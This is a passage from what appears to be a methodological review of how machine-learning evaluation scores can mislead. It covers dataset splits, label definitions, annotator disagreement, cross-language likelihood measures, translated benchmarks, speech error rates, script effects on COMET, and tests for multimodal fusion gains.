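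GLAM may still be better than the three earlier networks that Zhu and Li ran on the same splits, since it beat all of them with or without a validation set. But the re-run undermines the comparison of GLAM's 73.70% with scores from other papers.

Not all researchers have adopted the common test. In *EMO-SUPERB*, Wu, Chou and colleagues (2024) keep both speakers of a dialogue on the same side of the split, because a segment cut from a dialogue often contains some of the other person's speech. The ten-fold test doesn't do this. One system in the review scored 69.80% with five folds and 71.64% with ten. Antoniou and colleagues attribute such differences to the extra training data, but the partner's voice may also have helped. *EmoBox* (2024), which sets standard splits for 32 emotion datasets, and *Emotion as a Distribution* (2026) both use the five sessions as folds. Wu and colleagues also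 keep all the original labels, and object to merging happy and excited because they regard them as different emotions.

### One name for different categories

Papers on CMU-MOSI, a collection of video clips in which people give opinions, define "binary accuracy" in two ways. Each clip has a sentiment score from −3 to +3. As *MISA* (2020) explains, some papers separate negative clips from non-negative ones, which include clips that score zero. Others separate negative clips from positive ones and leave out the neutral clips. *MISA* reports both figures. *Learning Invariant Modality Representation for Robust Multimodal Learning* (2026) leaves out the neutral clips.

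Suppose a test has 450 negative, 450 positive and 100 neutral clips, and a model is right on 765 of the 900 that aren't neutral. Its accuracy without the neutral clips is 85%. The other definition counts neutral clips as non-negative. Under that definition, the model's accuracy is 82.5% (825/1,000) if it calls 60 of the neutral clips non-negative, and 86% if it calls 95 of them non-negative. Including the neutral clips can therefore raise or lower the score, and a reader can't calculate the change without the model's answers on those clips.

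This problem is deeper in hate-speech datasets, because their creators disagree about what hate speech is. Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020), in *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, compared six English datasets. In the collection of racist and sexist tweets that Arango and colleagues examined, the definition of hate speech has eleven parts. One part is criticising a minority without a well-founded argument, and an offensive screen name is enough under certain conditions. Another dataset requires that the message express hatred towards a group or aim to humiliate or insult its members, and it treats "offensive" as a separate category that can't overlap with hate speech. The same tweet could be labelled hateful in the first dataset and offensive in the second, so a model that gave it the same label both times would be scored as wrong on one of them.

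Fortuna and colleagues compared categories by averaging numerical representations of the words in each category's messages. The sexist tweets from the first collection were closer to the "toxic" comments in a Wikipedia dataset than to the "misogynous" tweets in a dataset about misogyny. These averages also reflect topic and writing style, so they are weak evidence about definitions. But labels were also inconsistent within the datasets. In the Wikipedia data, "obscene" and "insult" are supposed to be kinds of toxicity, yet 317 obscene comments and 301 insults don't have the toxic label.

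Fortuna and colleagues then ran the same classifier, Google's Perspective API, on all six datasets. Its F1 for hate speech was higher on the dataset with the separate "offensive" category than on one about immigrants and women, and lower still on the Wikipedia comments. Different definitions could explain this, but the share of harmful messages also ranged from about 10% to 83% across the datasets, which alone would have made F1 vary. Fortuna and colleagues conclude that most of the datasets are incompatible. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025) still finds that the same label can mean different things in different datasets, which makes models harder to compare.

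A dataset's written definition isn't a reliable guide to what a model has learned, either. *DefVerify* (2024) tested models trained on six hate-speech datasets against those datasets' definitions. For most of the datasets, the model failed to recognise some kinds of content that the definition mentions.

### Is there one correct label?

Accuracy, recall and kappa all assume that each item has one right answer. When annotators disagree, researchers usually choose that answer by a vote, and the voting rule determines which items remain in the test. Chou (2024), in *Revisiting Modeling and Evaluation Approaches in Speech Emotion Recognition*, calculated how many items two common rules discard. A majority rule keeps an item only if more than half of the votes agree, while a plurality rule needs only one emotion to have more votes than any other. The majority rule discards 31.4% of IEMOCAP and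 the plurality rule 25.3%. On CREMA-D, a collection of acted English speech, they discard 35.8% and 8.6% respectively, so two papers that both use "CREMA-D" could differ by more than a quarter of the dataset. People found the discarded items ambiguous, so the stricter rule probably makes the test easier.

Whether a vote among annotators finds the correct label depends on why they disagreed. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement noise if it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or mistakes, and signal if it comes from the nature of the task. Better instructions can remove noise, but researchers should record and study signal. Tasks vary in how subjective they are, so a single correct label makes sense for some and much less sense for others. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) adds that error and genuine variation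 can occur together. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) includes both in a statistical model, in which each annotator may have a personal "true" label for an item and may also fail to give it consistently. In this model, an annotator who gives the same clip two different labels has made an error, but two annotators who consistently disagree with each other may both be right.

Using the majority vote as the correct label also limits what a high score can mean. Suppose three people label every comment as sexist or not, and they split two to one on 30% of the comments. One of the three disagrees with the majority in each split, so the average annotator matches the majority label on only 90% of the comments. A model with 93% accuracy therefore predicts the vote better than the average annotator does, but it may not be better at recognising sexism.

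Scoring models against the full distribution of annotators' votes, instead of the majority label, can change their ranking. *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) describes the results of EXIST 2023, a competition on detecting sexism in English and Spanish tweets, for which six people labelled each tweet. The team that ranked first against the majority label ranked 14th to 16th against the distribution.

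Bazaid and Zubiaga also built an Arabic dataset of 6,731 YouTube comments, each labelled by three native speakers of its dialect. Training models on the distribution of votes hardly changed their F1 (averaged over classes) against the majority label, but the models matched the annotators better on disputed comments and worse on unanimous ones. The usual score doesn't help a user decide which version is better, because that depends on whether they care more about clear or disputed cases.

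### Labels for a particular use

A common label scheme for each task may suit nobody, even if it makes scores easier to compare. Social media platforms write their own definitions of hate speech and moderate by them, so a platform that bans insults against any group needs a test that uses that definition, even if the scores can't be compared with published ones. *DefVerify* is partly meant to help users choose a dataset that fits their purpose. Bazaid and Zubiaga recruited annotators from each dialect's country because judgements of sexism may vary between communities, and a single international scheme could erase those differences.

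In the Arabic tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and smaller fine-tuned models had fairly similar F1 scores but made opposite mistakes. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged too many harmless comments about gender, such as religious advice on modest dress, while the smaller models missed implicit sexism. A moderator who wants to avoid removing legitimate speech should care more about which mistakes a model makes than about a small difference in F1.

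Datasets can use specific labels and still allow some comparison of scores. Fortuna and colleagues recommend hierarchical schemes, in which narrow categories such as threats or insults sit under broader ones, and ask researchers not to invent new names for existing concepts. Researchers can merge narrow labels later to match another paper, but they can't separate happy from excited in a dataset that recorded only the merged class. If a paper publishes its model's predictions under the original labels, other researchers can also rescore them under a coarser scheme without retraining the model.

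## Can scores be compared across languages?

Whether a new method beats an old one and whether a model does better in one language than in another are separate questions, but they are easy to confuse when the methods were tested in different languages. Suppose that A is a new method tested in Spanish and B is an old one tested in English. The gap between their reported scores is the sum of a method effect, which is the difference between A's and B's scores in Spanish, and a condition effect, which is the difference between B's scores in Spanish and English. Anyone who uses the reported scores to compare the methods has to assume a value for the condition effect, so the comparison has every problem of comparing one model across languages.

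B may score lower in Spanish than in English because it handles Spanish less well, because the Spanish test is harder, or because the metric penalizes Spanish text more heavily. Researchers who only want to compare A with B can run B in Spanish without knowing the cause, but they can't determine whether B is worse at Spanish just by re-running it.

### Measuring how well a model predicts text

One way to compare languages is to measure how well a language model predicts the same content in each. Models read text as tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a word, part of a word or a single byte, and the program that cuts up the text is called a tokenizer. At each position, the model gives every possible next token a probability. If it gave the actual next token a probability of 1/2, that token costs 1 bit, and if it gave 1/8, the token costs 3 bits. Adding up the costs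 of all n tokens in a sentence gives the sentence-level negative log-likelihood:

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Other common measures divide this total by the length of the text. If the sentence has b bytes and c characters, then

$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{L/n}, \qquad \text{bits per byte} = \frac{L}{b}, \qquad \text{bits per character} = \frac{L}{c}$$

Lower scores are better on all of these metrics. A perplexity of 16 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens.

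The trouble is that languages differ in length, however one measures it. In UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, an English letter takes one byte, an Arabic letter two and a Chinese character three. Take two invented sentences with the same meaning, which cost a model 120 bits each:

| | Language 1 | Language 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost in bits | 120 | 120 |
| Bytes | 60 | 150 |
| Characters | 60 | 50 |
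| Tokens | 15 | 40 |
| Bits per byte | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Bits per character | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Perplexity | 256 | 8 |

The model encodes both sentences in the same number of bits, but language 2 looks much better on bits per byte because its characters take three bytes each. It looks worse on bits per character because it uses fewer characters. Its perplexity is far lower only because the tokenizer cut its sentence into more pieces, each easier to predict.

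Researchers adopted bits per byte to compare models with different tokenizers, but it isn't neutral even for that purpose. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, considered untrained models that treat every token as equally likely. With a vocabulary of V tokens, each token takes log₂ V bits, so the score is log₂ V times the number of tokens per byte. A larger vocabulary produces fewer tokens but requires more bits for each one, and the two effects don't cancel. The vocabulary size with the best score was about 24,000 for English web text, 504 for Hindi and 117,000 for Russian, even though none of the models had learned anything. The same objection applies to the sentence-level total, because the number of bytes in a fixed text is constant and the two measures must therefore rank tokenizers identically.

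### Fifty models in ten languages

*Apples to Apples?* (2026) tested which of these measures is safest for comparing scores across languages. It used 50 small models based on the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with one model for each combination of ten languages and five vocabulary sizes (8,192 to 81,920 tokens). The training texts, mostly film subtitles, were translations of one another, so no language had richer or more varied content than another. Each language had roughly 20 million words. The main test used FLORES-200, a set of sentences available in more than 200 languages.

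If a measure reflects how well the models have learned, its rankings should not correlate with text length. The table gives the rank correlations, where −1 means that longer text always gets a lower (better) score.

| Measure | Length of the text in | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per character | characters | −0.81 |
| Bits per byte | bytes | −0.94 |
| Perplexity | tokens | −0.93 |
| Sentence-level total | characters | −0.38 |
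| Sentence-level total | bytes | 0.14 |
| Sentence-level total | tokens | −0.19 |

Chinese ranked last on bits per byte and bits per character because Chinese sentences are short in both bytes and characters. Perplexity rankings mostly followed vocabulary size, and models with small vocabularies scored best in every language. Six larger models, each trained on about 400 million words of Arabic, Chinese or English, showed the same pattern.

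None of the correlations for the sentence-level total is statistically significant. But the correlations for characters and bytes were calculated from only ten languages. With that few, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate one.

A check on BLOOM, a multilingual model with published training data, is more persuasive. That data was 31.3% English, 18.3% Chinese and less than 1% Arabic, with no Russian. A sensible measure should rank these languages in roughly that order, but only the sentence-level total did. Bits per byte and bits per character ranked Chinese last, and perplexity ranked Russian first.

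The original GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English, shows how misleading perplexity can be across languages. Its perplexity on FLORES-200 was 49.8 in English and 9.5 in Russian, where lower is better. The published averages imply that its tokenizer split a typical Russian sentence into about 110 tokens, against 25 for an English one. Many of those Russian tokens are fragments of letters, and a model can guess the second half of a letter from the first without knowing any Russian. The total loss per sentence was 99 nats in English and 249 in Russian (a nat is about 1.44 bits). On a test that asks which of two sentences is grammatical, GPT-2 was right 97% of the time in English and 43% in Russian, which is worse than guessing.

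### Does the choice of translation matter?

A sentence has many correct translations, and a model predicts some of them better than others. Poelman and de Lhoneux (2026), in *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations*, tested how much this matters using about 2,000 English news sentences, each with four German versions: two independent translations and a heavy paraphrase of each. For about half of the sentences, the English score fell between the German ones, so either language could look easier, depending on the German version.

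The averages varied less. The average loss per token was between 6.43 and 6.64 for the four German sets and 6.91 for English, so German had the lower loss in every comparison. Poelman and de Lhoneux then regrouped the German sentences, putting the easiest version of each into one set and the hardest into another. The averages now ranged from 5.89 to 7.23, so the choice of set determined which language had the lower loss. This range shouldn't be treated as a typical error, because no translator would pick the easiest wording 2,000 times in a row.

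It is better read as a limit on how much wording could matter, although a translator who always writes plainly would shift a test set in the same direction.

*Apples to Apples?* repeats the experiment with the two independent translations and leaves out the paraphrases. The sentence-level total was lower for English than for either translation, and also lower than for a set made by choosing the translation with the lower total for each sentence. Rankings were unstable in samples of up to 100 sentences and stabilised at about 500, though this was for only one language pair. *Apples to Apples?* concedes in an appendix that including the paraphrases could have changed the result, but argues that paraphrases don't carry the same information. For example, "Can you play chess?" may be about whether someone has a board, whereas "Do you know how to play chess?" is only about the rules. This is a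 fair point, but translators face such choices too, so translations and paraphrases differ only in degree.

The two experiments also used different measures. Poelman and de Lhoneux report the average loss per token, which depends on the tokenizer, and they didn't test the sentence-level total on paraphrases. German was easier than English by their measure but harder by the total. The models differed as well, so the choice of measure may explain only part of the difference in results.

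In a second dispute, *Apples to Apples?* criticises a survey by Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026), *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models*, for recommending measures based on characters, bytes or morphemes (the smallest meaningful parts of words) over perplexity. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because the survey also warns that differences between scripts distort bits per character and bits per byte. Dividing by bytes or characters removes much of the tokenizer's influence when two models read the same text, but doesn't help when the texts are in different scripts.

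### Do parallel sentences carry equal information?

Comparing sentence-level totals across languages makes sense only if a sentence and its translation contain about the same amount of information. Differences in grammar make this only roughly true. The English phrase "my cousin" doesn't specify the cousin's sex, but a German translator has to choose between "mein Cousin" and "meine Cousine". If both are equally likely, a German model needs one extra bit to encode the choice, however well it is trained. If such choices added 6 bits to a 120-bit English sentence, a perfect German model would score 5% worse than a perfect English one.

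Shani and colleagues cite research finding that spoken languages convey information at similar rates per second. This is weaker support than it seems, because at similar rates a translation that takes longer to say would contain more information. *Apples to Apples?* notes that the literature is divided and that the total partly reflects the language itself, but describes it as the least biased of the common measures.

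GPT-2's totals of 99 and 249 differ by far more than grammar could plausibly explain, so a gap that large seems to reflect how well the model has learned each language. A gap of a few percent is weak evidence that the model has learned one language better than the other. Comparing two models on the same German sentences avoids the problem, since both have to predict the same choices.

### Translated test questions

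A model that predicts text better is also not necessarily more useful. Schaeffer and Koyejo examined 85 versions of one model, trained on the same documents with different tokenizers, and found that bits per byte barely predicted their scores on four tests of grammar, mathematics and programming. Most multilingual comparisons therefore use tasks with correct answers, and these tasks are usually translated from English.

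MGSM, a popular multilingual benchmark, consists of 250 school mathematics problems that professionals translated from English into ten languages. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, found that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French, a surprising gap for a language with so much training data. Some of the translated questions were wrong. In German, "every second glass" had become "each additional glass", and a question about how many girls were *not* in the girl scouts had lost its "not".

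The scoring program also misread some French answers, because French writers may put a dot or a space in large numbers where English has a comma. It read "2.000" as 2, for example. Fixing this raised GPT-5's French score by about 10 points, and correcting the questions added another 8.4. Its English score rose by 2 points because Peter and colleagues had also clarified 22 of the original questions. The gap between the two languages shrank from 17.6 points to 1.2, a difference of three questions.

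The size of the remaining gap is somewhat uncertain because Peter and colleagues looked for errors mainly in questions that most strong models had failed. They retranslated these questions and checked that models could now solve them. This search would have missed errors that made a question easier, so the procedure was bound to raise scores. The errors they list are still real, and *Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?* (2026) uses the corrected test because of them. Papers can now report scores from either version as "MGSM".

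Even a correct translation can change a task. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. In *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning*, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2020) pointed out that translating the two sentences separately reduces the number of words they share. If both English sentences contain "purchase", one translation may use the equivalent of "buy" and the other the equivalent of "acquire". Models rely heavily on shared words, so this alone can alter their answers. Artetxe and colleagues used this insight to raise the best results on XNLI, a standard multilingual test of this task, by 4.3 points for systems that translate the test into English and by 2.8 points for systems that train only on English. Readers would normally take gains of that size as progress in understanding other languages.

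Translated questions might also be too easy if they keep English phrasing that helps models trained mostly on English. *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (Lin, Liu and Li, 2026) reports several approaches to looking for this effect in Chinese tests, each of which gave a different result.

The first test compared three models' accuracy on English questions and on the same questions translated into Chinese and back. The models scored 2.2 points higher on the originals, with an uncertainty interval of 0.1 to 4.4. Without one model that often gave no readable answer, the difference was 1.5 points and the interval included zero. Translating back also introduces errors, which could explain a gap this small. An attempt to rate how visible the English source was in each question covered too few items to be informative.

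Lin and colleagues then had a language model rewrite 119 questions in more natural Chinese. Accuracy across five models rose by 2.5 points (interval −1.7 to 7.1), so awkward translation may be making the test harder. Accuracy rose by 10.3 points on the questions they had classed as most affected by translation and fell by 1.5 points on those least affected, but some of this difference would appear even if the rewriting did nothing. The most affected questions were those that all three models had passed in English but at least one had failed in Chinese, and the least affected were those that all three had passed in both languages. Scores therefore had room to rise in the first group but could mostly only fall in the second.

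A further comparison, using questions originally written in Chinese, showed no consistent effect either, so readers can't correct a translated score by subtracting a fixed amount. Lin and colleagues also found two history items whose Chinese and English versions were entirely different questions.

### Wording and format of the answers

Many multiple-choice tests count the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, without having it write anything, so they share the problems of likelihood. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained one model on English text and another on a Spanish translation of the same text, with tokenizers that compressed both languages equally. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the English model scored 71.6% and the Spanish model 66.3%. When the models had to write out their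 answers instead, the English model scored 33.1% and the Spanish model 33.2%.

Writing answers is much harder for such small models, so they might have tied despite differing in knowledge. But when Janeiro and colleagues gave each option several paraphrases and counted only the most probable one, the gaps between matched models fell below one point. Much of the English lead therefore seems to have come from how familiar the wording of the options was.

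Comparisons of written answers can also mislead, because a model may follow the required format more often in one language than in another. Bhowmik, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Script Fragmentation and Format*, gave ten models the same questions in English and Bengali and told them to answer in a fixed format. By exact match, one version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 45.8% in English and 63.8% in Bengali, but it had broken the format in 49% of its English answers and 20% of its Bengali ones. When a language model judged only the content, English scored higher, at 93.5% against 87.9% for Bengali. The Bengali questions were machine translations that nobody had checked one by one, so the remaining gap may partly reflect translation errors.

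### Questions tied to a culture

Even a well-translated question can be a poor test in another language. Researchers often test multilingual models on translations of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. *Global MMLU* (2024) finds that 28% of MMLU's questions require culturally sensitive knowledge, often about the West. Models rank differently on these questions than on the rest, so a multilingual ranking may partly depend on the models' knowledge of the West.

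The alternative is to collect questions locally. *INCLUDE* (2024) contains 197,243 questions from 1,926 examinations in 44 languages. These questions are closer to what local users might ask, but the exams differ in difficulty and mix of subjects. If a model scores 80% in one language and 70% in another, the second exam may have been harder.

Lin and colleagues compared six models on translated MMLU questions in Chinese and on the Chinese part of INCLUDE. Three OpenAI models each scored about the same on both. Two Chinese models, DeepSeek-Chat and Qwen-Max, scored 7.8 and 12.5 points lower on the translated questions, while a third, GLM-4.5, scored 4 points higher. The two lower scores could come from unnatural Chinese in the translations or from the models' familiarity with Chinese exams. Because the two tests use different questions, the data can't separate these explanations. A test originally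 written in Chinese is still a good way to choose between models for use in Chinese, because they all answer the same questions.

### Error rates in speech recognition

Speech recognition has a similar problem with units. The word error rate counts the words that a system substituted (S), deleted (D) or inserted (I), and divides by the number of words N in the correct transcript:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

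The character error rate applies the word error rate formula to characters instead of words. Words carry different amounts of meaning in different languages, which affects the word error rate more than the character error rate. For example, the Turkish word "evlerinizden" means "from your houses". If a system gets one letter wrong, the word error rate is 100% in Turkish and 33% in English, but the character error rate is 8% in Turkish (one of 12) and 6% in English (one of 16, counting spaces).

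Character error rates are not directly comparable across languages either. A Chinese character usually stands for a whole syllable, so one wrong character is a bigger mistake than one wrong letter. Counting spaces as characters can also distort the error rate. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), which covers Kikuyu, Dholuo and Kalenjin, also reports a character error rate that ignores spaces, because writers of these languages divide words inconsistently.

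Before scoring, researchers normalise the transcripts, for example by removing capitals and punctuation, so that harmless differences in spelling don't count as errors. The rules have to suit the language, but *Advocating Character Error Rate for Multilingual ASR Evaluation* (2024) explains that researchers who work with hundreds of languages often skip or simplify this step, which skews the results. Many use the code that came with OpenAI's Whisper model, which does only basic normalisation outside English, according to *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (2026). If a system writes "25" where the transcript spells out the number, the score may include errors that no listener would notice. Neglecting numbers changed the word error rate by up to 2% on a common benchmark, enough to make a comparison between good systems misleading. The Kenyan study warns against comparing its results with outside scores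 unless capitals, punctuation, special markers, character encoding and spaces are treated identically.

### The same translation in two scripts

The problem of units may also affect learned metrics, even though they judge meaning instead of counting words. COMET, a neural network that predicts human ratings of translations, has its own tokenizer. In *Making COMET Comparable Across Scripts*, Salvin and Hingmire (2026) tested whether its scores depend on the script. They took 1,400 human-rated translations from English into each of Gujarati, Hindi, Malayalam, Marathi and Tamil, and scored them with COMET both in their original script and in Latin letters.

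One Malayalam translation that the annotators judged flawless scored 94.4 in its own script and 56.2 in Latin letters. Romanising the text lowered average scores by 3 to 15 points in four of the five languages and raised them by 1 point in Marathi. COMET also agreed less with the human ratings in all five. Salvin and Hingmire trace this to the tokenizer, which cut the romanised text into more pieces that each carried less information.

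Scores in the original scripts are hard to compare as well. Gujarati's average COMET score was 14 points higher than Hindi's (85.7 against 71.8), but the gap shrank to 2.3 points when the text was converted to Latin letters. Whether a language used the Devanagari script, as Hindi and Marathi do, accounted for 22.9% of the variation in scores before conversion and 1.5% after it. These figures probably overstate the role of script. Translation quality may also differ between the Devanagari languages and the others, and conversion made COMET scores less reliable for separating good translations from bad ones, which would shrink any gap. The human ratings also cover only the original scripts, not the romanised versions.

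Salvin and Hingmire propose a correction called COMET-QN. It ranks the scores within each language and script, then replaces each one with the score at the same rank in a shared distribution. The order within a language stays the same, and agreement with human ratings across all languages and scripts together rises from 0.300 to 0.399. But the method assumes that translations are equally good in every language. If a system really is worse at Hindi than at Gujarati, COMET-QN erases the difference, so it can't show which language the system handles better.

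### What parallel items can settle

Having skilled people translate the same questions into every language removes several of these problems. A lower score can't then come from a harder exam or a different mix of subjects. If a model solves a problem in English but fails it in Telugu, a Telugu speaker can also check whether the translation, the scoring or the model is at fault. Human translation makes errors rarer, though MGSM shows that it doesn't eliminate them. It also can't make a question about American history equally familiar everywhere.

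Comparing copied scores across languages can mislead even when the tests contain the same problems. On the original MGSM, GPT-5 scored 80.0% in French, 0.8 points ahead of Google's small Gemma 3 12B model, which scored 79.2%. Comparing GPT-5's French score with Gemma 3's English score of 94.4% would instead put Gemma 3, a much weaker model, about 14 points ahead.

That comparison is misleading even though it uses one language and one test. After Peter and colleagues corrected the questions and how numbers were read, GPT-5 scored 98.4% in French and Gemma 3 scored 93.2%. The faults had lowered GPT-5's score by 18 points and Gemma 3's by 14, which hid most of the difference between them.

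## Does a multimodal gain come from the added input, the fusion design or something else?

A change of language or dataset is usually a nuisance when researchers compare methods. A change of modality is harder to classify, because the extra input may be what the authors are proposing. Suppose a new emotion-recognition system uses audio and a transcript, and its authors compare it with an older system that used only audio. The newer system almost certainly differs in other ways too, and each difference needs its own comparison:

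| What may have changed | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Information available | The new system trained with and without the transcript |
| Audio encoder | The old and new encoders inside the same system |
| Pretraining data | One encoder design pretrained on more and less data |
| Number of parameters | An audio-only model as large as the new system |
| Tuning | The same number of trial runs for every system |
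| Fusion | Several fusion designs with the same encoders |

The same problem arises when both systems are multimodal. *Mitigating Strong-Modality Collapse in Multimodal Learning via Inverted Asymmetric Fusion* (Kenneth, Khosmood and Edalat, 2026) proposes a fusion design called IAF, which leaves the strongest modality untouched and lets the weaker ones draw on it. On UR-FUNNY, where a system must classify lines from TED talks as humorous or not, IAF scored 70.72%. The best earlier result in the paper's table was 68.60%, a copied score for a system called MISA. Both systems start from the same basic features of text, sound and faces, so the lead of 2.1 points looks like an effect of the fusion design.

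But IAF received the sentences before the punchline, whereas MISA's score is for the punchline alone. Kenneth and colleagues had also trained IAF's encoders to imitate much larger modern ones, a step called distillation. Without distillation, IAF scored 68.91%, barely above MISA. The 70.72% was the highest of five runs with different random seeds, which averaged 69.70%. The fairest baseline is an ordinary fusion design that Kenneth and colleagues trained with the same context and distilled encoders. It also scored 68.91%, so IAF's fusion design added about 0.8 points on average.

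### Separating the encoder from the fusion

Researchers can separate two changes by testing every combination of them. In this invented example, a new system has both a new encoder and a new fusion design:

| | Simple fusion | New fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Old encoder | 70 | 71 |
| New encoder | 78 | 78.5 |

If a paper reported only the 70 and the 78.5, readers might credit the fusion design with the 8.5-point gain. The full table shows that most of the gain comes from the encoder, which adds 8 points with simple fusion and 7.5 with new fusion. The new fusion design adds 1 point with the old encoder and 0.5 with the new one. The encoder's exact share of the gain depends on which change is counted first, but it is at least 88% either way.

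Real tables can be less tidy. Kenneth and colleagues also tested IAF on MultiHuSE, a set of 2,407 video clips that show five styles of humour. They combined two text encoders (BERT and the newer E5) with two video encoders (VideoMAE and PE-Core), always using the same audio encoder. "Symmetric" fusion lets every modality draw on every other. The figures are percentage accuracies:

| | BERT, VideoMAE | BERT, PE-Core | E5, VideoMAE | E5, PE-Core |
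|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 68.3 | 68.3 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Early fusion | 67.2 | 70.4 | 64.3 | 76.3 |
| Late fusion | 68.1 | 68.6 | 71.3 | 71.5 |
| Symmetric fusion | 69.4 | 72.0 | 72.4 | 74.3 |
| IAF | 73.2 | 74.7 | 76.9 | 78.1 |

E5 with text alone scores 74.9, about the same as BERT with all three modalities, the better video encoder and the new fusion design (74.7). A paper that compared this BERT system with text-only BERT could report a multimodal gain of 6.5 points, though a better text encoder would have achieved the same gain without any sound or video.

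The fusion design also matters here. Replacing symmetric fusion with IAF adds 2.7 to 4.6 points, about as much as replacing BERT with E5 under IAF. With PE-Core, IAF beat symmetric fusion in all five test folds. However, Kenneth and colleagues trained the competing designs with IAF's settings instead of tuning each separately, which may have favoured IAF.

The ranking of the fusion designs also changes with the encoders. Early fusion comes second with E5 and PE-Core, but with E5 and VideoMAE it comes last, 10.6 points below text alone. A ranking from one paper may therefore not hold for another paper's encoders.

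In other cases the choice of fusion design hardly matters. *Investigating Multimodal Informativity under Different Partner Visibility Conditions in Video-Mediated Dialogue* (Ghaleb, Wong and Kobrock, 2026) used recordings of pairs of Dutch speakers, one of whom described unfamiliar objects for the other to identify. The models had to pick the right object, usually from 16, using the transcript, the speaker's gestures or both. The transcript alone gave 43.8% accuracy. Four standard fusion designs with identical encoders gave between 45.7% and 46.6%. Adding gestures therefore raised accuracy by about two or three points, while the choice of design changed it by at most 0.9 points.

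### Removing or swapping one modality

A unimodal baseline, a model that gets only one of the modalities, needs to be tuned as carefully as the multimodal model. Otherwise, the measured gain from the added input will include the benefit of better tuning. Researchers should also report a baseline for each modality, because it is not always obvious in advance which will be strongest. Text was strongest in MultiHuSE, but on MUStARD, a set of television clips for detecting sarcasm, Kenneth and colleagues got 78.1% from audio and at most 72.3% from text.

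A quicker test is to blank out one modality in a trained multimodal model. This shows whether the model relies on that input, but it can exaggerate how much the input improves performance. For example, a model that was not trained on blank transcripts may fail in ways that a model trained on audio alone would not. Retraining without the transcript is slower but gives a better estimate.

A multimodal model might beat even a fair unimodal baseline because its extra encoder adds parameters, regardless of what that encoder receives. Ghaleb and colleagues tested this by keeping the gesture encoder but replacing the gesture with one the same speaker made while describing a different object. On pairs of speakers absent from training, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 36.6%, below the 38.5% for speech alone. The extra encoder therefore did not help by itself, and the gain depended on what the gesture depicted.

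The right gesture improved on speech alone by 3 points. The other 1.9 points of the 4.9-point drop came from the wrong gesture misleading the model, so the drop overstates the value of gestures. Ghaleb and colleagues also sorted the items in the trial-level test, where other recordings of the same speakers could appear in training, by how confident the speech-only model was. Gestures raised accuracy from 18.8% to 25.7% in the least confident quarter and slightly lowered it in the two most confident quarters. Two papers could therefore report different values for the same modality because one had clearer speech.

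How much an input helps also depends on the model. Ghaleb and colleagues gave the same transcripts and gestures to Qwen3-VL, a large general-purpose model, and found no clear benefit from adding the gestures.

### Does the model combine the modalities?

A model can use both text and images without relating one to the other, for example by adding a score from the words to a score from the picture. Many papers on fusion claim that their design also captures interactions between the two, such as the sarcasm of a cheerful caption on a photo of a flood.

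Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, devised a test for that claim called empirical multimodally-additive projection (EMAP). Let f(t, v) be the score that a trained model gives to text t with image v. The model is additive if its score splits into a part for the text and a part for the image:

$$f(t,v) = f_T(t) + f_V(v)$$

EMAP finds the additive model whose scores are closest to those of the real one, as measured by squared error. The researcher runs the trained model on every text in the test set paired with every image, including pairs that don't belong together. The new score for item i is the average for its text, plus the average for its image, minus the overall average:

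$$\hat f(t_i,v_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} f(t_i,v_j) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} f(t_j,v_i) - \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j,k} f(t_j,v_k)$$

Take an invented sarcasm detector with two captions and two photos, where a positive score means "sarcastic":

| | Photo of sunshine | Photo of a flood |
|---|---|---|
| "Lovely day" | −2 | +2 |
| "Awful day" | +2 | −2 |

Every row and column averages zero, so EMAP gives all four pairs a score of zero and the detector can no longer tell them apart, which means its ability to do so came entirely from the interaction. If the scores had been 3 and 1 in the top row and 2 and 0 in the bottom row, EMAP would have left them unchanged. For the first cell, the row average plus the column average minus the overall average is 2 + 2.5 − 1.5 = 3.

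Hessel and Lee first tested EMAP on tasks that require interaction between the inputs. On artificial data, applying EMAP lowered a neural network's accuracy from 99.0% to 53.8%, close to guessing. They then used VQA2 and GQA, two sets of questions about pictures. The creators of both sets had balanced them so that neither the question nor the picture alone would be enough to answer correctly. EMAP lowered the accuracy of LXMERT, a leading model at the time, from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA2 and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA.

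The results were different on seven tasks that nobody had balanced, such as judging the sentiment of tweets or the intent behind Instagram posts. Hessel and Lee set new records on all seven with a linear model, which is additive by design. More powerful models sometimes did better, but EMAP often lowered their accuracy only slightly or not at all. Their advantage over the linear model usually came from something other than interactions, such as better use of each modality separately. Crediting that advantage to "cross-modal reasoning" would have been wrong even if the comparison was otherwise fair.

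EMAP doesn't measure whether an added modality is useful, since an additive model may benefit greatly from a second input. A small drop also doesn't prove that the task contains no interactions, because the model may have failed to learn them. The test takes a lot of computation on large datasets. A test set of 1,000 items requires a million runs, so Hessel and Lee suggest using random samples of about 500 items. They recommend reporting EMAP for the best multimodal model alongside the unimodal baselines.

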